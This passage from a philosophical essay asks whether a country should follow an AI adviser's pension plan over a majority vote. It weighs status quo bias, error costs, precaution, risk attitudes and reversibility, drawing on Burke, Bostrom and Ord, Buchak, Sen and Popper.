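A more ambitious argument holds that lasting institutions contain knowledge that nobody can fully state. In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), Edmund Burke wrote that each person's own stock of reason is small, and that people do better to draw on "the general bank and capital of nations and of ages". He thought inherited opinions often had a "latent wisdom" that clever people should look for before discarding them. He accepted some change, but wanted reforms to stay as close as possible to the character of the existing institution. Unlike the knowledge Hayek described, which is scattered among people living now, the knowledge Burke had in mind has built up over generations.

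Like the humility defender, Burke emphasized human ignorance and fallibility, and he praised earlier generations for acting under a strong sense of both. But he also thought an old institution had survived many trials that a new proposal had not yet faced, and this premise breaks the symmetry. If that is true of pension schemes, a citizen has a reason to lean towards the current one before she reads the adviser's report. When the adviser's typical error was $1,000, a leaning of just over $250 was enough to reverse her choice, so Burke's premise doesn't have to be very strong to matter.

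It is hard to tell whether an arrangement has survived because it is wise. Burke remarked that those who look for the hidden reason behind an old opinion seldom fail to find it. He meant this as praise, but such people would presumably find reasons behind bad opinions too. Bostrom and Ord discuss a similar argument about biology, that evolution would already have given us any trait worth having. They answer that circumstances change, so a sweet tooth that was useful when food was scarce is harmful when food is plentiful. They also point out that the drawbacks of some improvements once outweighed the benefits, that evolution may never have hit on others by trial and error, and that it selects for reproduction rather than happiness.

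Each answer has a counterpart for institutions. A pension scheme designed when few people lived to 80 may not suit a country where most do. Asking every citizen for a forecast of a reform's effects was once impractical, and no earlier country had a competent AI adviser to try and reject. An institution may also last because it serves those who could abolish it, and Barrett notes that a change often creates interest groups that can then preserve it. So age is some evidence of merit when an institution has faced competition, has had chances to fail, and still operates in conditions like those it developed in.

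Burke's argument also fits equal voting rather badly. In 1782, when few people in Britain could vote, the House of Commons debated whether to set up a committee on how well it represented the country. Burke opposed the proposal in *On a Motion made in the House of Commons*, a speech he drafted but never delivered. Universal suffrage is more recent, so someone who invokes the wisdom of ages to defend it today is defending an arrangement that a Burkean in 1782 would have treated as an experiment.

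### Why we know more about what exists

Barrett's version of the argument relies on what people can observe, not on hidden wisdom. He argues that we can judge an arrangement we live under much better than we can predict the effects of changing it, because institutions interact. A minimum wage and a cut in corporate tax may have different effects together than separately, so a mistake in predicting the effect of either carries over into the prediction for the two combined. Barrett borrows this point from the philosopher Gerald Gaus, who calls it "error inflation". The more features a reform changes, the larger the likely error.

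Errors also build up over time, because people respond to one reform by demanding further reforms. Some reforms provoke a backlash that reverses them, and others become almost impossible to change. Barrett thinks that nobody can forecast these sequences far ahead, particularly since inventions and wars will interrupt them.

In the pension case, this is a good reason to trust the adviser less when it recommends a reform that changes many things at once. But a larger typical error only shrinks the estimated gain, so knowing more about the current scheme isn't in itself a reason to think it better. A citizen might know her present job thoroughly, know almost nothing about one she has been offered, and still be right to expect the new job to be better.

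Barrett argues that if people are better at judging reforms after trying them, countries should treat proposals as hypotheses and test them rather than stay as they are. A parliament could enact a reform, monitor its effects and vote on whether to keep it, or several regions could run different schemes at the same time. He thinks a country should sometimes choose the reform it will learn more from over the one it expects to work better in the short term. On this approach, the pension ministry might run plan A in one region and perhaps plan D in another.

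A trial wouldn't settle the pension case quickly. Barrett and Buchanan (2023), in *Social Experimentation in an Unjust World*, accept that experiments may not yield relevant information, and a pension scheme takes decades to show most of its effects. But the advice to run trials where possible applies equally to the voters' new plan and the AI adviser's, so it doesn't support citing human ignorance only when the AI proposes a change.

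### If epistocracy had come first

The default reply assumes that democracy is what people already have. In *Are There Demographic Objections to Democracy?*, Gibbons asks his readers to imagine living under an epistocracy instead, perhaps with a restricted franchise or demanding qualifications for public office. Now and then they come across a book or a group of activists calling for democracy, some appealing to justice and others claiming that democracy would be "smarter". They would dismiss the second claim as conjecture about an untested system, just as many democrats now dismiss epistocracy. Gibbons concludes that which systems deserve serious consideration is "hostage to contingent facts" about which ones prevail.

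The case has a historical parallel, since until fairly recently states all over the world denied women the vote, and a default for the existing procedure would have favoured letting only men vote. Mill devoted much of *The Subjection of Women* to answering critics who claimed that women had traits that made them unfit to vote. Gibbons thinks that such claims, though most people now reject them, are hard to refute decisively, and a default would let the exclusion stand without anyone proving them. He adds in a note that the point would be the same if states had excluded all men and no women. Justice defeats the default in this case, because excluding women, half the adult population, wronged them whether or not their votes would have improved the laws.

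Gibbons's story is a stronger objection to some defaults than to others. Americans should perhaps keep miles while the French keep kilometres, because a judgement about whether switching is worth the disruption ought to depend on where one starts. But the story counts against inferring "democracy is better" from "we have no sufficient reason to leave democracy". A citizen of the epistocracy could reason in the same way to the opposite conclusion, and at least one of the two conclusions would be wrong. Used carefully, the default reply can give people who already vote on pensions a reason to continue, but it can't give people who have never had the vote a reason to want it.

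### Democracy's record

Critics of Gibbons can answer that his two countries aren't really alike, because democracies have a long record and epistocracies have almost none. Gibbons doesn't dispute that democracies have a long record. Even Brennan, who favours epistocracy, accepts that democracies tend to be richer than other countries and to protect civil and economic liberties better. Other researchers credit democracies with fewer famines and more effective climate policies.

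Gibbons disputes the second half, because democracies contain institutions run by experts, and those have a record too. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who argues that independent central banks have delivered lower inflation and steadier growth than banks under closer political control, and who makes a similar case for appointed judges and city treasurers over elected ones. But a country whose citizens care a great deal about inflation may be more likely to make its central bank independent, and would perhaps have had low inflation anyway. Elected parliaments also decide what a central bank is for and can change its powers. The record of central banks is therefore evidence for letting experts pursue an agreed goal inside a democracy, but not for replacing democracy. The pension ministry would give the adviser a similar role by letting it choose between plans by their effect on household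 income.

Gibbons also answers that a good general record isn't enough to justify any specific reform. To know whether a change would improve decisions, one needs evidence of how well the people involved make that kind of decision. A century of prosperity under elected governments doesn't show that lowering the voting age would help, or that the majority chose well between A and D.

He is right about this, but a general record can still justify a prior. If a country's institutions have worked much better than most of those tried elsewhere, its citizens should expect to do worse by replacing them with an arrangement they know nothing about. This reason weakens as they learn more about the alternative, and they would already know something about an adviser with a tested record. A good record also supports whatever produced it. If the current pension scheme has kept old people out of poverty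 for fifty years, that record counts against private accounts even when a majority has voted for them.

### Reversing the question

Bostrom and Ord designed their tests to detect status quo bias, which they define as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the existing state of affairs. They applied the tests to a safe technology for raising human intelligence. Many people think its consequences would be bad, and almost all of them would also think it bad to lower everybody's intelligence. Anyone who holds both views is committed to the odd position that our present level of intelligence happens to be better than any level slightly above or below it.

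The test works with any quantity that can rise or fall by small steps, such as the share of government decisions that follow an AI's recommendation. Suppose the share is 10 per cent, and a citizen says that raising it to 15 per cent would do more harm than good. If she would welcome lowering it to 5 per cent, she passes the test, since she thinks that governments already rely on AI too much and is not defending the present level. If she thinks that 5 per cent would also be worse, she has to explain why, because few shares can be better than those just above and below them, and it would be surprising if the country had arrived at one of them by accident.

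She has some good answers. She might say that both changes would be costly, or that the share is 10 per cent because officials adopted AI advice only where trials showed that it worked. The second answer is reasonable as long as officials keep checking. AI forecasts improved quickly between 2025 and 2026, so a share that suited one year's systems could be too low for the next year's.

If the defender of democracy answers only that the effects of more AI are uncertain, Bostrom and Ord can reply, as the symmetry objector does, that uncertainty supports the existing arrangement only if the expected losses from a change are larger than the expected gains.

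The test is less informative about the proposals that worry democrats most. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that it is less conclusive about very large changes, so the citizen can oppose moving from 10 to 100 per cent without seeming odd. The share of votes that governments override on an AI's advice is presumably about zero and cannot fall, so there is no opposite change to consider. It also matters which decisions make up the 10 per cent, because forecasting school enrolments is very different from sentencing offenders. Bostrom and Ord suspect that the test changes fewer minds about economic policy than about human nature, perhaps because people have more practice thinking about economic reforms.

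Asking about all unelected experts, human or artificial, avoids some of these problems. Suppose our citizen opposes giving them any more decisions than they now make. We can ask her whether she would rather put interest rates and criminal appeals to a popular vote. If not, she needs a reason why today's division between voters and experts is about right, and that reason can't be that voters should decide everything.

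### The double reversal

Bostrom and Ord also offer a double reversal test, which already takes account of transition costs and risk. In their example, a poison enters the water supply and slightly damages everybody's brain. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that would permanently raise intelligence by just enough to compensate, and it seems obvious that people should take it. Years after they do, the poison is about to disappear, and if nobody interferes, people will become cleverer than they were before the poisoning. It would be absurd to add more poison to prevent this. But if the higher level of intelligence would be good in that case, Bostrom and Ord argue, it would probably have been good to use the therapy even if there had been no poison.

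A similar story about AI advice would run as follows:

1. A large AI company fails, several ministries lose their systems, and the share of decisions guided by AI is about to drop from 10 to 5 per cent.
2. Other ministries begin to use AI advice on questions that they used to settle without it, which keeps the share at 10 per cent.
3. Years later, another firm restores the lost systems. If nobody interferes, the share will rise to 15 per cent.
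4. The government has to decide whether to withdraw the newer systems in order to return to 10 per cent.

Anyone who approves of the second step and rejects a withdrawal in the fourth has some reason to think that the country should have gone from 10 to 15 per cent at the start. But this conclusion is much easier to escape than the one about poison. A citizen might say that the ministries should have made more decisions without AI after the company failed. She might also favour withdrawal because she regarded the newer systems as a stopgap and wants officials to keep practising their own judgement. Few people value a high share of AI-guided decisions for its own sake, whereas nearly everyone wants to be cleverer. Even if she would keep the newer systems, she may have changed her mind because they have worked well for years. Nobody had that evidence at the start, so in that case her change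 of mind would not show that her original caution was a bias.

The poison story is still useful because it separates two meanings of "status quo", the current level of something and whatever happens if nobody intervenes. With AI advice the two may well differ, though most people who want to keep things as they are assume that they coincide. If officials adopt new tools one by one and software companies build recommendations into the programs that ministries already use, the share will rise without any decision by parliament. Keeping it at 10 per cent would then require new rules and inspectors. The default reply leaves unclear whether the country should hold the level steady or refrain from interfering.

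### Once the advice is routine

Suppose that twenty years from now, the ministry has been following the adviser on every pension question, and a party proposes to return these questions to the voters. The reasons that once supported keeping the vote now support keeping the adviser. Workers have planned their retirements around its rules. Returning to votes would be expensive, especially if the ministry no longer employs anyone who can prepare a pension plan. The adviser's way of deciding has lasted, so an admirer of Burke might look for latent wisdom in it. Citizens could judge the adviser's results better than they could predict the results of a vote. If the only reason to keep democracy was that it was the existing arrangement, that reason no longer applies.

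A country might reach this point without making a large change. Moving from 10 to 11 per cent departs very little from the existing arrangement, and once it has happened, 11 per cent is the existing arrangement. If the default moves with each step, it provides the same weak reason against every step and never stops the series. Bostrom and Ord use the same feature to argue for change. They imagine a succession of poisonings, each followed by a therapy and a recovery, until people are far more intelligent than they are today, and they ask at which point anyone should have refused. An opponent of AI advice could fix the default at some date, such as the year before the first ministry used it. But she would then have to say what was good about that year's arrangement, and its familiarity would not be enough.

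This gives the defender of voting a reason to argue about the first steps, while voting is still the default. She could argue that the vote has a value of its own, or that she expects the adviser's supporters to become powerful enough to prevent a return to voting. She should not argue that change is risky in general, because her opponents will be able to use that argument once the default changes.

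### Evidence, cost and attachment

One way to sort the grounds for a default is to imagine an otherwise similar neighbouring country where experts have always set pension policy, and to ask which of those grounds would still support voting there.

If elected governments have run good pension schemes for fifty years, that record is evidence for leaving the choice to voters, and the neighbours can study it as easily as anyone else. The latent wisdom Burke finds in institutions is also evidence when an institution has faced trials it could have failed. Such evidence has to concern the choice at hand, and it may favour the current scheme over the voters, or the neighbours' experts over both. Barrett's point that people know more about what they have concerns evidence too, but it is about the size of the likely error and doesn't show which plan is better.

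In the neighbouring country, the cost of change would favour the experts. It is a real reason in both countries, but it supports a different arrangement in each. Economists can estimate much of this cost, governments can often reduce it, and voters who want something new have to overcome it just as the AI does.

The remaining reason to prefer an existing arrangement is attachment. In one experiment that Bostrom and Ord describe, researchers randomly gave students either a mug or a large bar of chocolate, then offered each of them a swap. About 90 per cent kept what they had. The students may have grown fond of their presents, which is no mistake. The results of a survey of electricity customers in California are harder to explain by attachment. One group was used to a reliable supply and the other to a less reliable one, and both were offered six combinations of price and reliability. In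 the first group, 60.2 per cent chose the service they already had, and only 5.7 per cent chose the other group's cheaper service. In the second group, 58.3 per cent chose their own service, and 5.8 per cent chose the first group's more reliable one.

Such figures might arise because customers had already moved to suppliers they liked, but Bostrom and Ord report that many further experiments have ruled out explanations such as the trouble of switching. If so, each group's preference was poor evidence of which service was better. A poll in which citizens said they would rather keep voting on pensions would be equally poor evidence that voting produces better pensions, though it would be good evidence that they would mind losing the vote. A government should count that among the disadvantages of change.

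## When one mistake costs more than the other

A defender of the vote can also argue that one mistake would do more harm than the other. If the country wrongly follows the voters, the average household misses some income. If it wrongly follows the AI adviser, she says, it might wreck the pension system or get used to governments that ignore elections. A reasonable person will avoid the worse mistake even if it is less likely, as a motorist buys insurance without expecting to crash. On this view, doubt about the adviser does favour the voters, because the more we doubt the adviser, the more likely we should think the worse mistake is.

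This reply accepts the terms of the symmetry objection, since it adds another premise to the appeal to doubt. Whether it works depends on how large the two losses are and how anyone could know this.

### How sure one has to be

Let *p* be the probability that A is the better plan. Let *G* be the average gain from A if it is better, and *L* the average loss from A if it is worse. *G* is then the cost of wrongly keeping D, and *L* is the cost of wrongly enacting A. Enacting A is worthwhile if its expected gain exceeds its expected loss:

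*pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*

Adding *pL* to both sides gives *p*(*L* + *G*) > *L*, and so:

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *G*)

With equal stakes the threshold is one half, and a citizen who is 60 per cent sure of A should choose it. If *L* is 1.5 times *G*, the threshold is 1.5/2.5, or exactly 60 per cent, and any larger *L* favours D. If *L* is four times *G*, she would have to be more than 80 per cent sure. (Standards of proof in court can be understood as thresholds of this kind.)

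Under this rule, doubt alone can change a choice. Suppose the threshold for choosing A is 80 per cent, and reminders of failed forecasts lower a citizen's confidence that A is the better plan from 85 per cent to 75. She should switch to D, although she still thinks A is probably better.

### The stakes are estimates too

The rule does not favour D for the citizen who began with no leaning and ended up 67 per cent sure of A, with a revised estimate of $200. On the same assumptions, A is better by about $440 on average if it is better at all, and worse by about $290 if it is worse, so her threshold for choosing A is about 40 per cent. The $200 already includes the possible losses, so the defender can't subtract them again.

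She needs to point to a possible loss that the bell curve leaves out. For example, A might depend on a new kind of investment fund that could fail completely. If the fund has a 5 per cent chance of failing, and A has an expected gain of $200 otherwise, A is still the better bet unless the failure would cost the average household more than $3,800 a year. If the chance is 1 per cent, the loss would have to exceed $19,800, about two thirds of the income the adviser forecast under D.

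But the symmetry objector can ask why only A should have a hidden way of failing, since D might rest on a promise that a later parliament can't afford to keep. Suppose a citizen has no idea which mistake is worse, and thinks it equally likely that *L* is $400 and *G* is $100, or the reverse. Each then averages $250, and the threshold is back at one half. Saying only that following the AI *could* be far worse repeats the humility defence, with doubt about the stakes in place of doubt about the plans.

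People sometimes know more about the stakes than about the probabilities. A walker who finds a strange mushroom may have no idea whether it is edible, but she knows that poisoning is worse than missing a snack. The defender of democracy likewise needs to know which mistake would be worse. That would be hard to judge for two ordinary pension plans, since parliament could amend either. It is easier to judge for a law that gives the AI adviser standing authority, because one undetected fault could then affect many decisions, some of them hard to undo.

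### The precautionary principle

Environmental lawyers and philosophers have argued for decades about whether uncertain dangers justify caution. The United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions of this precautionary principle require measures against any activity that might do serious harm, even without proof that it will. A defender of the vote could treat AI advice as such an activity.

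Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the strong version of the principle "leads in no direction at all". Banning a pesticide may reduce the harvest, and blocking a drug may leave patients untreated. Since regulation, inaction and everything in between carry some risk, the principle forbids them all. He argues that it seems to give guidance only because people ignore some of the risks. In the pension case, either A or D might leave old people poor, so anyone who applies the principle to A must also apply it to D, and the country would then have no permissible plan.

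The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a narrower version of the principle in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, gives its four conditions: nothing is known about the probabilities of the outcomes, the precaution is certain to avoid catastrophe, very little is lost by taking it, and every alternative might end in catastrophe. The choice between A and D fails at least three of them. The ministry has some evidence about probabilities, enacting D does not guarantee a sound pension system, and choosing D would cost an estimated $1,000 a household. Refusing to give the adviser standing authority comes closer to meeting the conditions, because parliament could still adopt good advice one plan at a time, so little might be lost. But the refusal would not rule out catastrophe, because voters can choose disastrous plans too.

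Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. Nobody needs a special principle to accept a measure that has little downside and is certain to prevent a disaster, and the conditions give little help when they aren't met. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) goes further and denies that precautionary rules can be ranked from weak to strong.

Steel prefers to adjust the evidence a rule requires, the harm it covers and the precaution it recommends, subject to two constraints. Consistency means that a rule used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the least costly precaution that passes this test. "Reject any plan that might ruin the pension system" is inconsistent because it rejects both plans. "Reject any plan that would have gone bankrupt in the last slump" might reject A and allow D, if calculations showed that only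 A would have failed. Even then, A with a reserve fund might be more efficient than D. If the fund covered the danger for $50 a year per household, giving up the whole gain from A would be an expensive precaution.

Steel's version can therefore support the voters, but only when there is evidence that A poses a specific danger. The same rule would reject the voters' plan if it failed the test.

### Caution that does not rest on averages

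So far the citizen has compared average outcomes. She could instead use maximin and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, or use minimax regret and minimise the largest amount by which she might fall short of the best available result. Steel notes that both rules have been proposed as readings of the precautionary principle and that they can conflict.

Maximin and minimax regret favour different options if D would give the average household $33,000 when share prices rise and $29,000 when they fall, while A would give $30,000 either way. Maximin favours A because its worst outcome, $30,000, is better than D's, $29,000. Minimax regret favours D because D can leave the household at most $1,000 worse off than A would, while A can leave it $3,000 worse off than D would. Neither rule depends on how likely share prices are to rise.

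Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, defends a more moderate kind of caution. A person deciding between law school and music school might value success as a musician at 10, success as a lawyer at 1 and failure at either at 0. If her chance of success is 10 per cent in music and 99 per cent in law, the average values are 1 and 0.99, so she should choose music according to standard decision theory. Buchak thinks that she may reasonably choose law, because besides values and probabilities she has an attitude to risk, which determines how much weight the better outcomes get.

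Buchak represents this attitude with a function *r*. The value of a gamble with two outcomes is the value of the worse outcome plus *r*(*p*) times the difference between the two, where *p* is the chance of the better one. A risk-neutral person has *r*(*p*) = *p*. A cautious person might have *r*(*p*) = *p*², so a 10 per cent chance gets a weight of only 1 per cent. Music school is then worth 0.1 and law school about 0.98.

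If D is the fixed point of comparison, A is worth −*L* + *r*(*p*)(*L* + *G*), and a cautious citizen should enact it only if *r*(*p*) > *L*/(*L* + *G*). This raises the confidence she needs:

| Loss if A is worse, compared with gain if A is better | Neutral | Cautious, *r* = *p*² | Very cautious, *r* = *p*^2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| half as large | 33% | 58% | 64% |
| equal | 50% | 71% | 76% |
| 1.5 times | 60% | 77% | 82% |
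| 4 times | 80% | 89% | 91% |
| 9 times | 90% | 95% | 96% |

The attitude in the last column is close to the most cautious one that Buchak speculates is still reasonable. It gives the worse half of the possible outcomes nearly five times as much weight as the better half. She considers maximin unreasonable because it gives all the weight to the worst outcome.

Now a citizen who is 60 per cent sure of A, with equal stakes, may choose D. She can do so without claiming that the adviser is biased or that the voters are wise. I think this is the best form of the error-cost reply, but the phrase "fixed point of comparison" is a weakness. D is not a safe option, because nobody knows what household incomes will be under either plan.

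In the running example, if the citizen applies *r* = *p*² to the whole range of possible gaps between the plans, which average $200 in A's favour, she will value A at about $50 less than D. Suppose instead that she applies the same attitude to household income itself, that income under D has a typical forecasting error of $3,000, and that the gap between the plans is unrelated to whatever causes that error. She will then value A at about $180 more than D, because income is already so uncertain that the extra doubt about A raises the typical error only to about $3,030. She would prefer D only if A did markedly worse in the conditions that lower incomes under D, with a correlation between the gap and income under D above about 0.77.

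Buchak's theory concerns how people's lives go, so it calls for the second calculation. Being cautious about the gap means assuming, without argument, that the voters' plan is the safe one. That assumption is again a default, and it could not justify following a majority that had voted for something risky.

A person may also be ambiguity averse, meaning that they dislike options whose probabilities are unclear. Buchak's *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that risk avoidance is a better foundation for the precautionary principle than ambiguity aversion. Either attitude would turn a citizen against an untried plan, whether it came from the adviser or from a party manifesto.

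Buchak also observes that attitudes to risk matter less when a choice is repeated. A long series of coin flips that each pay ten dollars or nothing will almost certainly average about five dollars a flip, so even a cautious person will prefer it to a guaranteed four dollars a flip. Consulting an adviser on hundreds of small, unrelated questions is like taking this series of flips, so caution gives little reason to ignore the advice. A national pension reform is closer to a single flip. Giving a system standing authority over many questions is also closer to a single flip if a shared flaw would make its errors occur together.

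### Being cautious on other people's behalf

A citizen who alone pays for her caution wrongs nobody. But a pension plan binds everyone, so if she votes for D because she dislikes risk, or supports a government that enacts it for that reason, her neighbours may each lose $1,000 a year.

Buchak thinks people may be cautious on other people's behalf. Under her Risk Principle, anyone who chooses for another person should use that person's own attitude to risk if it is known, and otherwise assume the most cautious attitude that is reasonable. Her example is a driver who discovers that the back seat belts are broken. He needs his passengers' permission to drive them without belts, but he doesn't need it to fix the belts and arrive late, even if they would all have preferred to go without.

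She admits that this is odd. A person who ends up in the bad outcome can complain that nobody guarded against it, but a person in the good outcome can't complain that it might have been better. Decision theory doesn't suggest this asymmetry, and she does not know why it should exist, but she thinks it fits our practices.

The example may depend on lateness being a minor loss. If one passenger were on the way to hospital, delay would also be dangerous, and the driver could not call it the cautious choice. For a poor pensioner, living on $1,000 less than she might have had is a bad outcome, whichever plan produced it. If the government chose D to avoid a small chance that A would fail, she can complain that it ignored the much larger chance that D would leave her short of money for food.

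The Risk Principle doesn't reliably favour the vote either. The vote gives some evidence of the majority's attitudes to risk, less of the minority's, and none of the attitudes of children who will start paying contributions in ten years. Buchak applies her principle mainly to people like these, arguing that a climate policy must assume that future people are cautious because we don't know that they aren't. If a majority votes to put everyone's pension into shares and the adviser recommends a guaranteed income, the principle gives the government a reason to follow the adviser. Buchak sees some force in the worry that requiring every affected person's consent would ignore people who are willing to take risks, so she settles for a balance between present and future people that is still very cautious.

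### What democracies seem to prevent

The defender needs to know which mistake would be worse, and she may look to history for evidence. Perhaps democracies make mediocre decisions but rarely catastrophic ones. If so, a country that weakens the vote risks losing its protection against catastrophe.

The economist Amartya Sen made the most famous claim of this sort. In *Development as Freedom* (1999) and earlier work, he argued that no substantial famine had ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. He compared India, which has had no major famine since independence in 1947, with China, where tens of millions died between 1958 and 1961 while officials reported inflated harvests. Elected governments have a strong incentive to prevent famine, and newspapers warn them early.

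Sen's evidence comes from historical cases, and much depends on what counts as a famine and as a functioning democracy. Critics have pointed to severe hunger under elected governments in Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. Still, the contrast is large and the mechanism is plausible. In the late 1990s, the economist Dani Rodrik compared countries and found that democracies had steadier growth and coped better with economic shocks from abroad. One objection is that stable countries may be more likely to become democracies and remain so.

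Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, found a way to reduce this problem. Leaders often lose power because the economy is doing badly, so a change in growth after a change of leader is weak evidence that the leader caused it. But when a leader dies of illness or in an accident, the timing has nothing to do with the economy. In data on 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, they found that growth shifted more than usual after 57 such deaths. A difference of one standard deviation in the quality of a leader, roughly the gap between an average leader and one better than five in six, changed growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. Kellogg Insight's *Do Leaders Matter?*, a summary from Northwestern University's business school, reports that growth varied 31 per cent more than normal after these deaths.

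They found the effect in autocracies, especially those without parties or legislatures to restrain the ruler, but not in democracies. That fits the idea that democratic institutions limit the damage a bad leader can do. However, the test can miss a real effect if there are few cases or if each leader resembles the last, and a democratic leader who dies in office is often succeeded by a colleague from the same party.

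The finding also applies to gains as much as losses. Suppose incomes of $30,000 grow at 2 per cent a year under a constrained government, and at either 0.5 or 3.5 per cent, with equal chances, under an unconstrained one. After ten years, incomes are about $36,600 in the constrained country and either $31,500 or $42,300 in the other, an average of $36,900. Someone neutral about risk would slightly prefer the unconstrained government, but someone who gives the better outcome a weight of *p*², here a quarter, would value it at only $34,200. The evidence that democracy narrows the range of outcomes therefore favours democracy only if we also accept Buchak's caution or have further evidence that bad rulers do more harm than good ones do good. *Leader Value Added*, a World Bank paper, adds that the study provides little evidence about any particular leader's contribution, so it doesn't show a country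 how to pick a good one.

Evidence about average growth avoids this difficulty. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) studied 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, covering 122 transitions to democracy and 71 reversals. It estimated that 25 years after a country becomes democratic, its GDP per person is about 20 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been, or roughly 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year.

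Countries tend to democratise after their economies have slumped, so a naive comparison can confuse the effect of democracy with that of the slump. Acemoglu and colleagues dealt with this in three ways. They controlled for each country's earlier GDP and permanent characteristics, they modelled how likely each country was to democratise given its recent GDP, and they used waves of democratisation among neighbouring countries to predict each country's own changes. All three methods gave effects on income of about 20 to 25 per cent. The last method assumes that, once other regional influences are accounted for, a regional wave affects a country's income only by making it more democratic, and a critic might doubt that. Earlier studies had found no effect or a negative one, which Acemoglu and colleagues attribute partly to those studies ignoring the slump.

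These studies compare democracies with autocracies run by people, and none of them examines a government that sometimes follows an AI's advice instead of its voters. Acemoglu and colleagues measured several institutions together, including competitive elections, limits on the executive and, to a lesser extent, civil rights. A country that enacted A against a vote would keep nearly all of them. Voters could still remove the ministers, and newspapers could still report that pensioners were going hungry. If Sen is right about why democracies escape famine, these are the protections that matter.

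Standing authority would weaken them, because ministers could no longer change a failing plan and could tell angry voters that they were not responsible for it. So the historical evidence supports the defender in setting a high threshold for any arrangement that removes the power to dismiss and correct those who govern, but it gives her much less support for setting a high threshold for accepting one recommendation.

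### Rule by a council of experts

The epistocratic council that Brennan proposed is a case closer to AI authority. Vandamme (2019), in *What's Wrong with an Epistocratic Council?*, examines a version in which citizens vote on which competences the entrance exam should test. He grants, for the sake of argument, that the council would be better than a democracy at finding effective means to its ends, but objects that a good decision must also be impartial, meaning that it doesn't favour some people for morally arbitrary reasons.

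Vandamme describes two ways the council could fail. In voluntary misrule, its members might deliberately serve their own interests, or those of lobbyists, since the public couldn't remove them. In involuntary misrule, they might mean well but misjudge how policies affect people whose lives are unlike theirs. The second seems more relevant to an honest adviser. An exam can't select for impartiality any better than for the moral motivation that Kogelmann discussed, and power can change the people who pass. Elections produce information about other people's lives and give rulers a reason to listen to it. Vandamme thinks that democracies do this badly, but that nothing else seems likely to do it better.

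Like the humility defence, his argument starts from the fact that nobody knows for certain what justice requires. But it also claims that equal inclusion reduces the risk of biased decisions, which breaks the symmetry. He concedes that such arguments, made without direct evidence, have limited strength, and that taking the vote from one person, or a very few, would probably make no difference to the quality of decisions. The case for including literally everyone may therefore also need a procedural argument, at least against hypothetical examples that he considers politically implausible.

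An AI adviser with standing authority is a harder case for Vandamme than a human council, because it has no financial interests of its own to protect and could in principle take in complaints from every household. Yet a system that maximises average income can overlook a small group, and its developer or the ministry might shape its recommendations. Vandamme's claim that danger grows with power therefore still largely applies. He thinks a council that only wrote reports and made recommendations could be useful to a democracy, because the stakes would be lower and its members would have less reason to scheme.

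Critics of epistocracy often predict that whoever sets the exam will write it to favour their own supporters. Gibbons, in *Epistocracy and the Problem of Political Capture*, thinks they exaggerate, because courts might strike down a rigged exam and the opposition could teach its supporters to pass it. He accepts that the danger is still serious, but says that if it counts against epistocracy, it also counts, other things being equal, against many institutions that people support. A ministry could rig an AI adviser in a similar way, by choosing which plans it compared and what it measured. Opponents could challenge this in court or have another system check the figures. If defenders of democracy treat the risk of capture as a reason not to follow the AI, they should also treat the risk that lobbyists capture a parliament or a referendum campaign as a reason not to follow the vote.

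### Losses that are easy to overlook

The harm from wrongly following voters tends to look smaller than it is. Sunstein points out that people mind losing what they have much more than missing a gain of the same size, and that they worry more about unfamiliar risks than familiar ones, even when the familiar ones are larger. He notes that plane crashes get far more public attention than heat waves. Newspapers would print photographs of the pensioners ruined if plan A failed, but nobody could point to the $10 billion a year the country would lose if plan D cost ten million households $1,000 a year each.

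In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), Sen and Jean Drèze observed that although India had avoided a famine like China's, its ordinary death rate was so much higher than China's that the extra deaths exceeded the Chinese famine's toll every eight years or so. Poor health care and chronic hunger killed these people a few at a time, and their deaths didn't decide any election. A country can therefore avoid the worst single disaster and still lose more lives, and a free press, which is good at reporting catastrophes, may be much less good at reporting what happens every year. Indian democracy may not have caused the difference in death rates, so the comparison doesn't show that autocracy is better.

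The threshold rule can include such deaths. Suppose an adviser recommends a safety law that voters have rejected. If it works, it will save 500 lives a year for twenty years, or 10,000 in all. If it goes wrong, it will cause a disaster that kills 50,000. A person neutral about risk should support the law if the chance that it works is above 50,000/60,000, or about 83 per cent. The very cautious person in the last column of the table needs a chance of about 93 per cent. If the chance of disaster is 5 per cent, the law has a 95 per cent chance of working, so both should support it.

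A defender of the voters can answer that the 5 per cent is only another estimate, perhaps from the same adviser. But to justify keeping the voters' choice, her doubt would have to raise her estimate of the chance of disaster to about 7 per cent if she is very cautious, and to about 17 per cent if she is neutral about risk.

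## Keeping decisions reversible

A mistake does less harm if a country can undo it. Defenders of democracy can therefore argue that democracy is valuable because it lets people dismiss bad rulers and abandon bad policies. This argument is close to the one about error costs, but it doesn't require predicting which plan is likelier to fail or claiming that voters choose well. A citizen who distrusts every forecast, including her own, has good reason to want the power to reverse decisions.

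### Getting rid of bad rulers

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known version of this argument in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). Popper (1988) restated it in *From the archives*, an article for The Economist, for readers who he thought had missed the point. Political thinkers from Plato to Marx had asked who should rule. Popper wanted to ask instead how to set up a state so that people can get rid of bad rulers without violence. The best answer he knew was a constitution under which a majority vote can dismiss the government. He didn't claim that the majority would always be right, or even usually right.

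Popper emphasized human ignorance as much as anyone who defends democracy by appeal to humility. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because new knowledge changes societies and nobody can know today what people will discover later. That doubt applies equally to voters, ministers and AI advisers. Popper concluded from it only that a country should be able to correct whoever turns out to be wrong. He did not treat it as evidence for the voters' plan, so the symmetry objection does not apply to his argument.

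For the same reason, his theory gives little support to plan D. Popper thought that the people rule nowhere and that governments always do. If the government enacts A against the vote, citizens can still throw it out at the next election, so the system still meets Popper's test of a democracy. He wrote in a 1987 essay for Der Spiegel that all that matters is whether people can remove the government without bloodshed, and he accepted a vote in parliament as one way to do so.

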